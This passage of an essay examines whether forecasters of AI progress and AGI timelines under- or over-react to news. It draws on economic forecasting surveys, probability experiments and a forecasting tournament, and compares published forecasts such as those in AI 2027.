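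The lag shrank substantially after a few quarters of recession, and forecasters showed little delay after the attacks of September 11, 2001. People seem to catch up quickly when the news is too big to miss. If AI forecasters are similar, they may have absorbed METR's November report on Anthropic almost at once, even if they had been slow to react to ordinary model releases. Correcting their forecasts for the usual lag would then make the predicted dates too early.

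Even when the slope is large, correcting for it may improve forecasts only a little. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation that correcting average forecasts for their latest revision would have cut the mean squared error by only about 5% between 2007 and 2009. Most of the error could not be predicted from the revision.

### Why a group can lag when its members overshoot

These slopes are for averages of many forecasters. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, also fitted the line to individual forecasts, using two surveys of about forty US forecasters each. Their 22 series covered output, prices, unemployment and interest rates. The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 of the 22, meaning the group reacted too little, but the slope for individuals was negative in 14, meaning the typical forecaster reacted too much. In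 forecasts of nominal GDP, for example, the slope was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

This can happen when each forecaster knows something that the others don't. Suppose everyone expects a test score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and each person then gets a private clue whose error has a standard deviation of 20. A Bayesian should move only 20% of the way towards such a noisy clue, but suppose people move 30%. Someone whose clue is 90 goes to 62. When a clue is 90, the true score averages 58, so this person has over-reacted.

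Suppose the true score is 70. With many forecasters, the errors in their clues cancel, so the average clue is also 70. The average forecast moves 30% of the way to 70, reaching 56. Someone who could see all the clues would have forecast almost 70. The slope is −0.33 for individuals and about 2.3 for the average, because each person over-reacts to their own clue but does not react to anyone else's.

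The 50% exaggeration in this example is roughly the average that Bordalo and colleagues estimated when they fitted a model of this kind to their data. However, they found that individual forecasters under-reacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates.

If AI forecasters behave like this, "update all the way" is good advice for someone who publishes a survey average but bad advice for the respondents. Respondents would do better to react less to their own impressions and more to what other people have seen, provided those people have separate information. Staff at AI companies do, since they use models that outsiders can't. But most outside forecasters read the same published results, and the more information people share, the less their average should lag.

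The surveys suggest that economic forecasters have much less information in common. Fewer than four in five forecasters revised in the same direction in 54% to 90% of quarters, depending on the variable. On the LessWrong chart of AI forecasts, by contrast, everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Private clues are therefore a less convincing explanation of a lag in AI forecasts, though the chart covers few people.

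Careless reporting would also cause a statistical problem in a study of AI forecasters. If someone accidentally states too high a forecast, their revision is too large and the outcome falls short of the forecast, so the slope looks negative even if they reacted correctly. Bordalo and colleagues still found over-reaction when they compared revisions for one date with errors for another, which largely avoids this problem.

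The other comes from pooling people with lasting differences of opinion. Forecasters who always expect too much progress keep revising down after disappointing news, but the outcome is still lower than they forecast. The reverse happens to those who always expect too little. Pooling both groups produces a positive slope, which looks like under-reaction to news but may come from their starting beliefs. A group that includes both Kokotajlo and people who expect AGI in 2080 would have this problem, so fitting a separate line for each person would be better. When Bordalo and colleagues did so, the typical forecaster still over-reacted.

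### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Whether a person moves too far also depends on what they are reacting to. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with 500 people recruited online. A computer picked one of two decks, green or purple, with equal probability. In the main version, the share of diamonds in one deck equalled the share of spades in the other. The participants knew the shares, saw one card, and stated the probability of each deck. If 55% of the green deck are diamonds and 55% of the purple deck are spades, the correct probability of green after seeing a diamond is 55%.

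The experiment covered 16 strengths of evidence, from almost worthless to very strong. People over-reacted when the card justified less than 60% and under-reacted when it justified more than about 67%. To describe the pattern, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler measured the strength of a card by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, S, and found that people treated it as

0.88 × S^0.76

According to this formula, a card that justifies 55% takes people to about 56.5%, and one that justifies 90% takes them to only 83%. People treated the weakest cards as roughly twice as strong as they were. They over-reacted to cards that justified less than 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and under-reacted to stronger ones.

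This result helps explain why psychologists long thought under-reaction was the normal mistake. One survey of comparable experiments listed over 500 treatments, and in all of them the evidence justified a probability of at least 60%.

In the earlier example of a new AI model that keeps up with the trend, the likelihood ratio was also 1.8, so people might judge it about right. They would overreact to weaker news and underreact to stronger news. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on AGI by 2035 and reads ten minor pieces of news over a year, all pointing to early AGI and each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125. Together these should raise the forecast to 45%, but if the forecaster reacts to each one like the people in the experiment, the forecast will reach 59%. A second forecaster who also starts at 20% reads a single report with a likelihood ratio of 10. This should raise the forecast to 71%, but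 by the same formula it reaches only 57%, which is lower than the first forecaster's 59% despite the much stronger evidence.

This mistake makes a forecast swing too much when small pieces of news point both ways. It exaggerates a drift only when they mostly point one way, and it doesn't favor either conclusion. The result might change if the forecaster considered all ten pieces together, because participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards.

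Unlike people forecasting AI, the participants could also work out the strength of each card from the numbers in front of them. But they had little at stake, since only five of them, chosen at random, received a bonus of $10 or $100. Augenblick and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in markets, using more than 5 million bets on over 20,000 sporting events and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index.

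The researchers could not observe how strong each piece of market news was, so they used the time left until the question resolved as a proxy. Today's news is usually weak evidence about share prices in three months and fairly strong evidence about tomorrow's. They then compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty fell. Months before an option expired, prices swung back and forth although traders were learning very little. In the last two weeks, prices moved no more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and sometimes less. Sports bets followed the same broad pattern.

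### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Atanasov and colleagues followed 515 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The participants answered 481 questions, half of which lasted less than about three months. On average, they made two forecasts on each question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at a time.

Forecasters who updated often and in small steps had an average Brier score of 0.29 (lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5), while those who made rare, large changes scored 0.43. Forecasters who moved in small steps were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Forecasters who updated often started out no better than others but were much more accurate by their last forecast.

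Forecasters in the tournament under-reacted slightly. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each person's final forecasts as if all their updates had been smaller or larger. Cutting the updates by up to 30% made scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones.

However, the same forecasts failed the movement test in the other direction, moving too much for their initial uncertainty, especially among people who made large changes. Both results can be right, because a bad first forecast also causes excess movement. Suppose someone says 10% when the evidence justifies 30%, then learns the answer. Their expected movement is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.25, while their initial uncertainty was only 0.09. The excess arises because they began too confident, not because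 they over-reacted, and their expected movement would have been smaller if they had begun at 30%.

Some AI forecasters may have been in this position. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland put about 20% on AGI by 2036 in July 2022. Eighteen months later his median was 2038, so he presumably put the chance of AGI by 2036 well over 20%. If it was 45%, he had moved 25 points between published forecasts, more than the average step in the tournament. Larger steps were typical of the less accurate forecasters there, but this one would reflect a poor starting point at least as much as a poor reaction. He may also have made smaller changes without publishing them. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large, sudden developments are common, as they arguably are in AI.

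### AI forecasts that have come due

Short-range forecasts about AI have often been too low. Examples include Lifland's forecasts for MATH and MMLU, the forecasts Todd reviewed, and the prediction about unwritten reasoning that GPT-6 Astra beat. At the end of 2024, scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, were again higher than Lifland would have guessed.

An underestimate alone doesn't show how anyone responded to news, even when it looks like under-reaction, as it does here. Suppose two people forecast 60 on a test and the score is 80. One started at 40 and raised the forecast after seeing a strong new model. The other said 60 from the start and saw no relevant news. Both were 20 points too low, but only the first person's error can be evidence about updating, and only as one of many cases. Forecasters who adjusted quickly after one surprise, as the better ones reportedly did with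 AI's progress in mathematics, would show a large first error followed by a slope near zero.

Forecasts of interest rates show that people can lag behind a trend and still over-react to news. In the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used, the average forecast of every interest rate was too high, by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. They think this is probably because rates fell for decades and forecasters only partly adjusted to the decline. Yet for the interest rate on the safest corporate bonds, where forecasts were 0.47 points too high, the slope for individuals was −0.22. When these forecasters lowered their forecasts, they tended to lower them too far given the latest news, even though their forecasts were still too high on average. AI forecasters who keep underestimating test scores could be making both mistakes. If so, they would need to expect a faster trend but react less to each new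 model.

The scenario in *AI 2027* was wrong in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take just over three. Critics can fairly cite this against anyone who treated the scenario as the probable outcome.

This is weaker evidence against the scenario writers' own forecasts. Two versions of the model behind the scenario gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or leave out something important. If we take the scenario's date as mid-2027 and Lifland's median as mid-2030, the scenario allowed a little over two years from publication and Lifland a little over five, so his median required only about 42% of the scenario's pace. By this crude calculation,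 progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland's median required. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and part of Lifland's extra time was for problems that might appear only later.

In 2025 he moved his forecast later, and by April 2026 he had reversed part of that change, which looks more like over-reaction. But the change came partly from correcting a model, and neither date can be checked until AGI arrives.

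### Comparing worried and unworried forecasters

If pessimism distorts how people read evidence about AI, worried forecasters should make different errors from unworried ones. Two forecasters on the AI Futures Project's list may illustrate this. Kokotajlo, whose median was already 2029 in 2021, later wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected. The test results of 2022 badly surprised Lifland, whose median had been 2060.

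Two people are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and the comparison is also unfair. When AI improves quickly, anyone who predicted an early date will be less surprised, whether they chose it through good judgment or fear, and in a slow period the same prediction would make them look worse. Since people who expect AGI soon also tend to be more worried, comparing the accuracy of more and less worried forecasters over a few years mostly measures how quickly AI improved in those years.

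A fairer comparison would match worried and unworried people who start with the same probability on the same question, then measure their errors after disappointing results. In the example of the four forecasters, the person who halves the weight of slow news is exactly right after fast news and ten points too high after slow news. If worried forecasters make this error and unworried ones with the same starting point don't, the critics have a good case. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave probabilities for events before 2030, which will provide some of the data for this comparison as those questions resolve. With eleven people on each side, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

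### From next year's tests to the date of transformative AI

A record on short-range questions helps show how well a forecaster anticipates AI's progress on tests over the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about their date for transformative AI, because forecasters disagree about that date for other reasons. Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest that economists forecasting inflation up to a year ahead differ mainly in what they know, but over two or three years they differ more in their theories of the economy. Transformative AI may be much further away than that. Two people can both predict next year's test scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, because they interpret those scores differently.

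Forecasters may err in one direction on short-term questions and in the other on long-term ones. Traders in S&P 500 options over-reacted to news when the outcome was months away and, if anything, under-reacted in the last two weeks. After an impressive new model, AI forecasters could likewise raise their predictions of next year's test scores too little and move their AGI dates too far. Someone who has often underestimated test scores therefore can't assume that their AGI date is too late. Their forecasts of how much work AI will do inside companies would be a closer check on that date, since these also depend on whether good test scores turn into useful work.
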